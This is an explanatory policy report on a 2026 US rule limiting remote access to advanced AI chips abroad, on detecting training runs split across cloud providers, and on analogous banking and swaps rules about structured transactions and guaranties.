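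Mondaq reports that, in the same rule, BIS split its programme for approved data centres in two partly because different companies may own the building, own the chips, provide security and use the computing. Companies with the broader approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. A company that owned some chips and leased others would have had to work out whether the leased chips counted as its own before it could calculate the percentage.

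BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including its small-order allowance, and the new rule's text says the older rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### The 2026 limit on access

The remote-access rule adds a new section, 744.24, to the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide access to" more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The access counts if it is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of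 a high probability. The only exclusion is for systems that recommend products or content. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

BIS (2026) says the rule stops companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". BIS issued the rule but says in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

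The new limit is much lower than its predecessors:

| Measure | Limit | Equivalent in H100s | Whose total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reports, 2023 order and 2024 proposal | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster |
| Diffusion Rule allowance, 2025 | 26,900,000 TPP a year | 1,699 | The company receiving the hardware |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | Covered companies with access at one centre or several linked ones |

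Even fewer of the newer chips are needed to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would exceed it. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as before, 758 H100s draw about 1 megawatt. BIS guidance in May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small for training a leading model. At 40% of peak speed, it performs 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. At that rate, it would take about a year to pass the European training threshold and about ten years to pass the one in the American state laws. The limit therefore also covers many companies that use the chips only to run finished models.

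### Adding up the access

Suppose two data centres in Malaysia each rent 400 H100s to subsidiaries of the same Chinese group. Each provides access to

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP,

which is well below the limit. If the two centres are linked, their total is 12,665,600 TPP, and a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send covered chips to either one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Two centres with different owners might therefore qualify if a customer's software ran them as one system, but common ownership without shared workloads would not seem to be enough. The customer could create such a link without either operator knowing, although comparing the operators'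 customer records might reveal it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing for Chinese and other covered customers separate from the rest.

The limit applies to a data centre's total across all customers. The rule refers to access for "companies", so a centre that rented 80 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, or 800 in all, would apparently exceed it. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked centres and have access to about 111 million TPP, more than nine times the limit, without any centre exceeding it. A rule meant to limit what one developer can train would have to add up that developer's access across all data centres.

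TPP also does not depend on how long the chips are rented. Renting 800 H100s for a day provides access to 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the limit, and costs about $35,000 at $1.80 per chip-hour. Renting 700 for a year stays under the limit, although it supplies more than 300 times as many chip-hours and costs about $11 million.

### The main user of a data centre

BIS says that a separate test, in section 744.23, has applied since 2023. That section requires a licence for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China or another covered country. BIS now reads this to include a centre where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. This test depends on a share, so it can apply to a small centre that is far below 12,000,000 TPP. These cases show the difference:

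| H100s rented to covered companies | Share of the centre | TPP | Above 12,000,000? | A user above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 6.3 million | No | No |
| 400 of 1,000 at each of two linked centres | 40% | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
| 400 of 700 | 57% | 6.3 million | No | Yes |
| 40,000 of 100,000 | 40% | 633 million | Yes | No |
| 80 to each of ten companies, of 1,000 | 8% each | 12.7 million | Yes | No, unless the companies count as one |

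An operator can lower a customer's percentage without taking away any of its chips. In the third row, adding 150 chips for other customers would cut the Chinese company's share from 57% to 47%. The result may also depend on whether "total compute" includes idle machines. A customer using 400 chips in a centre of 1,000 has 40% of the capacity, but if 500 chips are idle, it has 80% of those in use.

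### Parents, intermediaries and later changes

The remote-access rule attributes a subsidiary's computing to its parent's country. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing counts as Chinese even if it alone signs the contract and pays the bills. BIS had already taken this view of direct chip sales. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement covered such subsidiaries wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

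The rule is less clear about minority ownership. BIS expects data centres to check whether customers have any direct or indirect owners or controllers in the covered countries, and says in the preamble that this should prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". But the licence test, as National Law Review quotes it, covers only headquarters and ultimate parents. If a Singapore company has a 30% Chinese shareholder, the operator should discover the shareholder, but the company may still not be covered. Jones Day describes the covered group more broadly, as including companies that people or entities in those countries own or control. The difference could matter most for spin-offs, since a Chinese group could give its overseas cloud business to its own shareholders and leave it with no parent.

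The words "to or for" also cover access through an intermediary. If a Thai reseller rents 800 H100s and passes the access on to a Chinese developer, the reseller's nationality doesn't exempt the arrangement. Jones Day adds that a licence is required when someone uses remote access to train or supply models that then go to covered companies. On that reading, a Singapore developer that rented 800 H100s, trained a model and delivered it to a Chinese customer could bring the data centre under the rule, even though the customer never used the chips. It is less clear how much computing to attribute to a customer that buys only a few answers from a model running on a large cluster.

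A data centre can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the machines stay where they are. An operator that bought 1,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later rented 800 of them to a Chinese company would need a licence, whether or not it took part in the original export. According to WilmerHale, the duty can fall on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. Where a special-purpose company owns the chips and leases them to the operator, both may therefore want to control who can rent the computing, while a landlord that supplies only the building faces less risk.

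The supplier must be able to show what checks the data centre's operator makes on its own customers. If the operator cannot or will not give enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption prevents a supplier from escaping the rule by not asking. It could also block a lawful sale if the operator's contracts forbid it to name its customers.

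### The exception for recommender systems

Computing used only by a "commercial recommender system" needs no licence, provided that someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Such systems rank, filter or suggest products or content, and include the video feeds of social media companies. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

It is unclear how much computing power counts when a customer runs both kinds of system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot at the same centre. If the exception removes the first group from the total, the remaining 500 provide 7.9 million TPP, and no licence is necessary. If any other use forfeits the exception, all 2,500 count, and the total is 39.6 million TPP. National Law Review describes the exception as covering access used exclusively for recommendations, which favours the first reading. WilmerHale describes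 it as covering a data centre that provides computing only for that purpose, which favours the second.

The amount of computing involved may be large. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk says the customer is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The revenue figure doesn't measure computing or show what the chips are used for. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so BIS would need usage records to tell whether the customer had kept to the exception.

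### Prepaid capacity and guaranties

The test doesn't mention money, so the treatment of prepayments and guaranties depends on its wording about access. "Will provide" covers access that hasn't begun. Suppose a Chinese company prepays in January for 1,000 H100s at a new centre in Japan, to be available from July, and the supplier ships the servers in May. If the supplier knows of the contract, it knows that the centre will provide access to 15.8 million TPP, so it needs a licence before shipping. An unpaid reservation for the same chips would have the same effect, because the promised access is what counts and payment only makes it more certain.

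A prepayment that doesn't specify chips cannot be converted into TPP. At $1.80 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 5.6 million chip-hours. The customer could use them to run 634 H100s for a year, which is 10 million TPP and below the limit, or about 2,570 H100s for 90 days, which is about 41 million TPP and above it. Until the customer chose, the supplier would have to judge from the centre's size and the customer's plans whether access above the limit was highly probable. A prepaid option raises the same difficulty, because the customer may never use it.

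A guaranty alone should not count toward the limit. If a Chinese company guarantees the rent of an unrelated Singapore cloud provider and receives only a fee, it gets no access to the data centre, and no one is providing computing "for" it in any ordinary sense. If the guaranty also includes a right to take over the chips after a default, "will provide" might apply once a default becomes highly probable. If the guarantor took over the chips, the change of use would need a licence if the cluster exceeded the limit.

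If a Beijing company guarantees every contract of a supposedly independent Singapore customer, the operator should ask who controls that customer. An American guarantor wouldn't help a Chinese tenant, because the tenant would still have the same access.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology, and BIS had long advised that "providing computational capacity" fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud computing but has not become law. That support suggests the agency once thought it needed the extra power.

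The BIS rule requires a licence for the hardware and treats remote access as a use of that hardware. Its text calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because export rules have long restricted goods based on what the buyer will do with them, and a supplier that sends chips abroad is plainly exporting something.

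BIS's claim to authority is weaker for chips that are already installed. An operator that changes customers exports nothing, so BIS has to treat the change as a transfer to regulate it. The rule also requires data centres that already provided "significant" computing to covered companies to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. According to Morrison Foerster, centres that don't comply "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's main threat is to cut off their supply of new chips, a threat that doesn't depend on treating the rental as an export.

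### Was the renting already illegal?

BIS's claim about past conduct covers only chips that a supplier exported on behalf of a covered company, including cases where that company was the main remote user of a centre. It does not treat all renting since 2023 as a violation. BIS says that those in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". On this reading, an operator whose Chinese customer accounted for 30% of a centre's use would have nothing to disclose, but it might have years of violations if that share were 60%.

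The wording of the 2023 rule gives BIS some support. If a Chinese company asks a supplier to fill a Malaysian data centre with chips that no one else will use, the chips are arguably "for" that company. The 50% figure is harder to derive from that wording. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing also gave operators reason to think renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

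The history of the 2023 requirement adds to the confusion. The Diffusion Rule moved it to another section of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the requirement had survived, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that it had. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that the same guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with the export rules. That would not protect an operator whose rentals themselves violated those rules, though operators could reasonably have found it reassuring.

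BIS might find it easier to penalise a supplier that knew in advance who the main user would be than an operator that bought chips for general use and later found a large Chinese customer.

### Centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 30,000 H100s in Virginia without bringing the data centre under the rule, but could not rent 758 in Johor unless the centre's supplier or operator had a licence. National Law Review points out that the preamble also refers to data centres outside the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the matter.

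The exclusion makes some sense if the rule is meant to keep hardware within reach of American law, since the government can inspect a centre in Virginia far more easily than one abroad. But a model trained in Virginia can be copied to Beijing, so the exclusion makes little sense if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can train. It is also unclear how the rule treats systems split between the United States and another country. If a Chinese customer uses 400 H100s in Virginia and 400 in Johor as one system, the Johor centre exceeds the limit only if the American chips count.

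The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The access limit has no such exemption. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive 1,000 H100s to serve local customers without a licence, but it needs a licence to rent all of them to a Chinese company.

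### The cancelled Oracle–Tencent lease

In early November 2026, before BIS released the rule, the American cloud company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese technology company Tencent. ChinaTalk reports that American officials had expressed concern. If the chips were H100s, the lease would have given Tencent access to about 1.6 billion TPP, 132 times the new limit.

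The same 100,000 chips would have been roughly at the old cluster threshold. If they had passed it, and Oracle had kept the machines and sold time on them, Oracle would have had to report the cluster because it possessed it. Tencent's access alone would not have triggered a report. Under the 2026 rule, Tencent's access is the trigger if the chips are outside the United States, and Oracle's possession doesn't trigger anything. The length of the lease doesn't matter under either rule.

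### Enforcement

ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year and has given no specific factors for deciding them, so the rule could become close to a ban or close to a formality. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

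Large sites may be fairly easy to identify. Three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at centres linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. An inspector could use those figures to estimate a centre's total capacity, but not to find out who uses it.

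Intermediaries are harder to police. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia. That is enough power for nearly 49,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 64 times the limit. The investigation has not established that Megaspeed broke the law, but the case suggests that a large amount of capacity can depend on whether one customer answers honestly.

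The rule was in force by early December 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Neither Jones Day's 1 December account nor Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, mentions an amendment.

### How much computing the rule could affect

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026. Its April estimate, from an earlier model, was more than a third. Rented chips make up a larger share of the computing that could train the most advanced models, a third by its estimate, because they tend to be in larger clusters. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and some of them depend on inferring which data centres have Chinese tenants.

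The newsletter measures the rule's effect by how long it would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing. Each additional ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If that relationship holds throughout, stopping 20% of the rentals would delay Chinese companies by slightly over two months, and stopping 60% would delay them by slightly over six.

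The percentage is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's model and accounts for about half of the spread in its results. It depends on how much renting the rule legally covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much capacity leaks through intermediaries. The model also counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, so it leaves out smaller rentals still above the legal limit. It measures only computing, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability between American and Chinese AI models to be narrower than the gap in computing, since Chinese developers can learn from or copy others' existing models.

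## Training split among cloud providers, and the banking rule on split cash transactions

Compute structuring means dividing AI work among several accounts or cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where customers "structure" cash transactions by splitting them into amounts too small for a bank to report. American law counts some transactions together and makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

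The benefit of splitting training among cloud providers depends on the threshold. A company that spreads its rentals over unlinked data centres can keep each centre below the American limit on remote access. The training thresholds set by Europe and by American states count all the computing behind a model, so splitting doesn't change the total and only hides it from outsiders.

Suppose a developer divides the earlier run of 30,000 chips for 100 days equally among four providers. Each provider performs about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If a law required providers to report any run above 10^26 operations, none of the four would have to report, although the whole run exceeds the threshold.

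In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with cyberattacks (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). Each report would have included the customer's name, address and "means and source of payment". The part of the proposal on training relied on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Under the state and European laws, the developer reports.

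### Detecting a split run

The most detailed detection method comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They argue from assumptions about what cloud companies can do and did not try the method on real workloads. They assume that:

- fewer than ten providers can host the training of the most advanced models;
- providers record each job's hardware, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data;
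- providers verify who their customers are;
- providers share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator, using identifiers instead of names;
- a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Based on the last assumption, Seferis and Fist consider the threat contained if detection forces a developer to stretch a run over three years or more, because other developers' models will be far more advanced by then.

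Their method first sorts jobs using limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potentially training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 per job, so that a piece one-hundredth the size of the whole run would still register. Each piece in the four-provider example is 26 times that limit.

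The method then adds up one customer's jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, the regulator inspects the customer.

The speed limit could cause many false alarms. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a leading model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40% of peak speed. A company could easily exceed this by running a popular chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few customers to be large enough to inspect, but far more companies probably rent 2,600 chips than train leading models.

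They identify only one failure, a run whose parts need to exchange almost no data, for instance because the developer trains them independently and combines them at the end. They note that nobody has shown that this works for the largest models.

The method's other assumptions could fail too. It adds up jobs under a single customer identifier, so two subsidiaries with different identifiers would have separate totals unless the identity check traced them to a common owner. And if a developer leases chips and runs them itself, no cloud company keeps records of its jobs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would also cover AI companies' own computing divisions, but those companies would then be reporting on themselves.

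### How much can a developer hide?

Newer training methods let distant machines exchange data much less often. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report reductions of up to 500-fold, and describe a model trained over the internet whose machines synchronised once every 38 minutes. They think regulators will struggle to detect parts of a training run carried out simultaneously with different cloud providers unless those providers share information, and that work on customer identification is moving too slowly. They point out that leading companies already train across several data centres, largely because one site may not have enough power. Splitting a run is therefore weak evidence of evasion by itself.

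Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a different case, in which a developer buys its own hardware and spreads it over many small sites. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, the registration limit in a proposed international agreement. Rahman estimates that hardware for a run of 10^25 operations would cost $31 million and fill 34 sites. Hardware for a run of 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion and fill 4,706 sites.

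Rahman estimates that the run of 10^26 operations would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2.1 × 10^25. The simulation also extrapolates far beyond the largest real run that used these methods, which took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about one two-hundredth of 10^26.

Rahman disagrees with Seferis and Fist about whether network traffic would reveal hidden training. Rahman expects internet providers to be very poor at detecting it, because each site's traffic can be modest, encrypted and irregular. Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave enough to detect. Part of the disagreement comes from who is observing the traffic. A cloud company can see which job sends data and where it goes, while an internet provider sees only a building's connection. At 40 megabits per second, an upper figure in Rahman's analysis, a site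 would send or receive about 430 gigabytes a day. That would look odd for a job that is supposed to be isolated, but not for one that serves customers.

Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a registration limit based on memory as well as speed. The memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 operations by about half. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, which searches financial and purchasing records for undisclosed computing, and compares it to how banking investigators find split cash transactions.

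Rahman doesn't test the accounting method or rate it against the others. The method is most convincing for very large purchases, such as the $441 million of hardware that Rahman estimates for a hidden training run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The $31 million needed to reach the European threshold would be much harder to spot, given that Alphabet prepaid 27 times that amount in six months on leases that had not begun.

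### Recognising training from the hardware

Any method that adds up training jobs must first recognise them, and a customer may disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether routine chip readings reveal disguised training. They recorded nine measurements every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without looking at the customer's data or model. Their 1,404 test runs covered nine Nvidia processors, on machines with up to eight processors each.

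Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training samples and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. At those rates, a provider with 10,000 ordinary jobs and ten hidden training jobs would flag about 306 of the ordinary ones, so about one flag in 30 would be correct. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging a job, but would then miss more training.

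Rahman and Tajdari also built 20 families of disguises over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. The classifier averaged 95.2% on unseen disguises designed without knowledge of it. When they designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version, the retrained classifier caught 43–87% of those it had not seen. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised runs that used several processors together. That is encouraging because large models need many processors, but results from a machine with eight processors may not hold for a cluster of 30,000.

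The readings must also be genuine. A cloud customer normally can't alter them, but a company that runs its own hardware could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware. Even genuine readings show only that a chip is training something, not whether jobs at four providers belong to one model or four.

### Leases, invoices and prepayments

Financial records can help connect the jobs. Heim and colleagues note that providers already hold billing information and basic data on hardware use. In the four-provider example, each provider would bill 18 million chip-hours, or about $32 million at $1.80 an hour. H100s running at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic would need nearly 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. No single invoice covers that much, but the four together total 72 million. A regulator that saw all four would know that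 the customer could have passed the threshold, but not whether it did.

If the developer opened the four accounts through four companies, the technical records would show four customers. Payments from one bank account, or prepayments funded by the same parent, would give a regulator reason to add the accounts together. A shared guarantor is less reliable evidence. Google guarantees leases for both Fluidstack and Anthropic, but a regulator should not treat them as one developer on that basis.

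A regulator can use leases to find chips that appear in no cloud company's records. Prepayments and reservations give earlier warning than hardware readings, which aren't available until the chips are running. But the regulator would still need the developer's training logs, or technical evidence that the jobs exchanged data, to find out whether the work went into one model.

### Privacy and the Fourth Amendment

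The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but it generally doesn't protect information that a customer voluntarily gives to a business. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), for example, the Supreme Court allowed the government to obtain from a telephone company the numbers a person had dialled. Lu reasons that records of computing purchases and usage would probably be unprotected too. These records include invoices and prepayment records.

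Lu expects stronger protection for encrypted training data and models, although courts haven't settled the question. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone doesn't create a constitutional right to privacy. A law that made providers search customers' files could also turn them into government agents, and their searches would then have to meet constitutional standards. Several appeals courts have held that a duty to report known child sexual abuse material doesn't make providers government agents, because the law doesn't require them to look for it.

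On this reasoning, a duty to report chip-hours is much safer than a duty to inspect models. Continuous hardware readings reveal no content, but the government would find it harder to call them ordinary business records if a provider collected them only because a law required it. Lu also sees a free-speech problem in requiring providers to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, because they would be giving an opinion rather than a fact they already hold.

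### The $10,000 cash rule

Under the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of" the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches are counted together.

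Suppose a shop owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and an employee deposits another $6,000 for the shop at a second branch that afternoon. If the bank knows both deposits are for the shop, it must report $12,000. If the employee goes to a different bank, or waits until the next day, neither deposit triggers a report.

Since the 1980s, splitting cash transactions to avoid the reports required for large ones has been a separate crime, even when the transactions are spread across different banks and days. Banks must also report suspected splitting that involves $5,000 or more. Both types of report go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which can compare reports from different banks.

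In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court considered what a person must know to commit this offence. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and came to pay with $100,000 in cash. After learning that the casino would have to report the payment, and that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he went to several banks and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each.

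Ratzlaf plainly meant to avoid the reports, but the trial judge had told the jury it could convict him even if he didn't know that splitting the money was illegal. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, five to four, because the statute punished only "willful" violations, which the Court read to require that knowledge. It observed that people may keep deposits small for reasons that are not sinister, such as fear that a bank's report will attract burglars.

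Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring later that year. Prosecutors must still prove that a person knew about the reporting duty and split transactions to avoid it, but they no longer have to prove that the person knew structuring was a crime. The law still applied to people whose money was legal, and in 2019 Congress limited the Internal Revenue Service to seizing structured funds that came from an illegal source or were structured to conceal another crime.

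### What would carry over to computing

The table compares ways of splitting cash with similar ways of splitting a training run, supposing that cloud providers had to report large runs.

| Split | Cash | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches of one bank, or two accounts at one provider | The bank adds them if it knows they are for one person | The provider could add them from its own records |
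| An agent acts for someone else | The transaction counts toward that person if the bank knows | The provider would need to know who owns or pays the customer |
| Two days, or two successive jobs | No report, but a crime if done to avoid one | The provider could add them if the rule covered the whole training period |
| Two banks, or two providers | No report, but a crime if done to avoid one; FinCEN can compare any reports it receives | Nobody could add them without shared records |

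The words "by or on behalf of" would carry over well, because they cover subsidiaries and resellers, whoever signed the contract. The November 2026 export rule already does something similar: it "looks through the direct customer", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the customer checks it calls for mainly concern the country a customer's owners come from, and do not add up one customer's computing across providers.

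The one-day period would not suit computing, because training takes months.

A separate structuring offence would add little to the European and state laws, since a developer that hides a large run already breaks its own duty to report. The offence would matter if providers had to report, because a developer could then split a run so that no provider saw enough of it to report. The intent standard that Congress adopted after Ratzlaf would protect a developer that used four providers because no single provider had enough chips.

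Intent might be harder to prove with computing than with cash. A series of $9,500 deposits looks suspicious because the depositor knows the exact amount and limit. A computing contract specifies chips and hours, which don't fix the number of operations. Prosecutors would probably need internal messages or plans that explained why the developer split the work.

Adding up work across providers would require a shared register, which does not yet exist. The register would have to list each customer's chip-hours, link subsidiaries to their parents, and include leased and owned clusters that no cloud company runs. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers instead of names to protect privacy. But every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, so whoever issued the identifiers would have to know the names. A government agency would be better suited to issue them than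 the providers, which compete and would be reluctant to reveal their largest customers. Even then, an American agency might never see the part of a run that a developer placed with a foreign provider. Seferis and Fist consider international coordination the main obstacle to shared reporting.

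## Guaranties counted toward limits on swaps, campaign gifts and bank loans

AI regulators have no settled way to count a guaranty, but three older American rules offer models. Swaps regulation counts the full size of a trade if an American company guarantees it. Campaign-finance law divides a guaranteed loan among the guarantors. Bank lending limits mostly disregard outside guarantors and combine loans to borrowers that depend on the same money. The swaps rule is the most instructive, because banks began removing guaranties from their contracts soon after the regulator began counting them.

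### The swap-dealer threshold

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on an interest rate, a price or some other variable. Suppose a company agrees to pay a bank 4% interest on $100 million for a year in exchange for a variable rate on the same amount. If the variable rate averages 5%, the bank owes the company a net $1 million. The $100 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands.

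A company that deals in swaps must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) if its dealing over 12 months exceeds $8 billion in notional amount. It must count dealing by companies under common control with it toward this total, unless they are registered themselves. Eighty swaps like the one above would bring a dealer exactly to the threshold, although the net payments on them might be only $80 million. The CFTC made this threshold permanent in 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer De Minimis Threshold* (2018).

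Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American swaps rules cover foreign activities only if those activities have a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce, or if covering them is necessary to prevent evasion. A guaranty can create such a connection, because an American parent that guarantees its London subsidiary's swaps has to pay if the subsidiary can't. The danger became clear in 2008, when trades by the London office of the insurer AIG contributed to a $182 billion rescue by American taxpayers, according to *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation (Levinson 2015).

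The current rule is section 23.23 of the CFTC's regulations, CFTC's *Cross-border application*. An American company counts all its dealing. A foreign company usually counts only three kinds of swap:

- swaps with American customers;
- swaps on which an American company guarantees the foreign company's own obligations;
- swaps with a foreign customer whose obligations an American company guarantees.

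The first and third have exceptions. For instance, a foreign dealer can leave out a swap of the third kind if the customer is a registered dealer or the guarantor is not a financial company.

Suppose a London company deals in $5 billion of swaps with American customers and $25 billion with foreign ones. Without any guaranties, its total is $5 billion and it does not have to register. If its American parent guarantees $4 billion of the foreign swaps, the total rises to $9 billion and the company must register. Under the rule's wording, a right to collect "in whole or in part" is enough, so a parent that promised to cover only the first $1 million of losses on those swaps would still add $4 billion to the total.

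The guaranty brings the swaps into the London company's total, and sometimes into that of the dealer on the other side, but not into the parent's. The CFTC's separate test for "major swap participants", large users of swaps that aren't dealers, can attribute positions to a guarantor. That test is the closer parallel to a compute rule that assigned a tenant's chips to Google because Google had guaranteed the rent.

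### How banks removed their guaranties

The CFTC's first policy on foreign swaps, the *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement* published in July 2013, applied to foreign affiliates with an American guaranty and defined a guaranty broadly. A later staff letter, CFTC (2025), summarises the definition as any commitment to provide "a financial backstop or funding against potential losses". According to Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Relief to Simplify Cross-Border Swaps Regulation* (2026), the definition included "keepwells", in which a parent promises to keep a subsidiary solvent, and equity commitment letters, in which the parent promises to put in more capital.

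Even this definition left out support that a parent had not promised. Levinson reports that banks relied on a footnote under which only "explicit" promises counted. *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks’ Regulatory Alchemy* (Greenberger, 2018) identifies it as footnote 563 of 662. Greenberger, a law professor and former CFTC official who strongly criticises the banks, says that in August 2013, a month after the policy appeared, the swaps industry's main trade association privately sent its members contract language for removing guaranties. The industry's standard contract had provided for such guaranties since 1992.

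Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, had warned the CFTC about the loophole in 2012, saying that banks might reclassify their affiliates as non-guaranteed. A former bank official told Levinson that the banks' lead lawyer had also raised the idea that year, but the lawyer says it came up only after the CFTC issued its final policy.

Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* reports that one large American bank removed the guaranties between its London affiliate and about 20 foreign dealers. The dealers had reason to agree because the change protected them from American rules too. In July 2014 the CFTC wrote to the five largest American swaps banks to ask about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*.

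No figure isolates the effect of removing guaranties. The most direct estimate comes from Michael Beaton, a derivatives lawyer, who told Levinson that the five banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by the middle of 2014. Levinson also cites trade-association data showing that American banks' monthly trading of euro interest-rate swaps with other dealers fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. Much of this business continued, but the banks now booked it through London affiliates without guaranties, and the data counted those affiliates as European banks.

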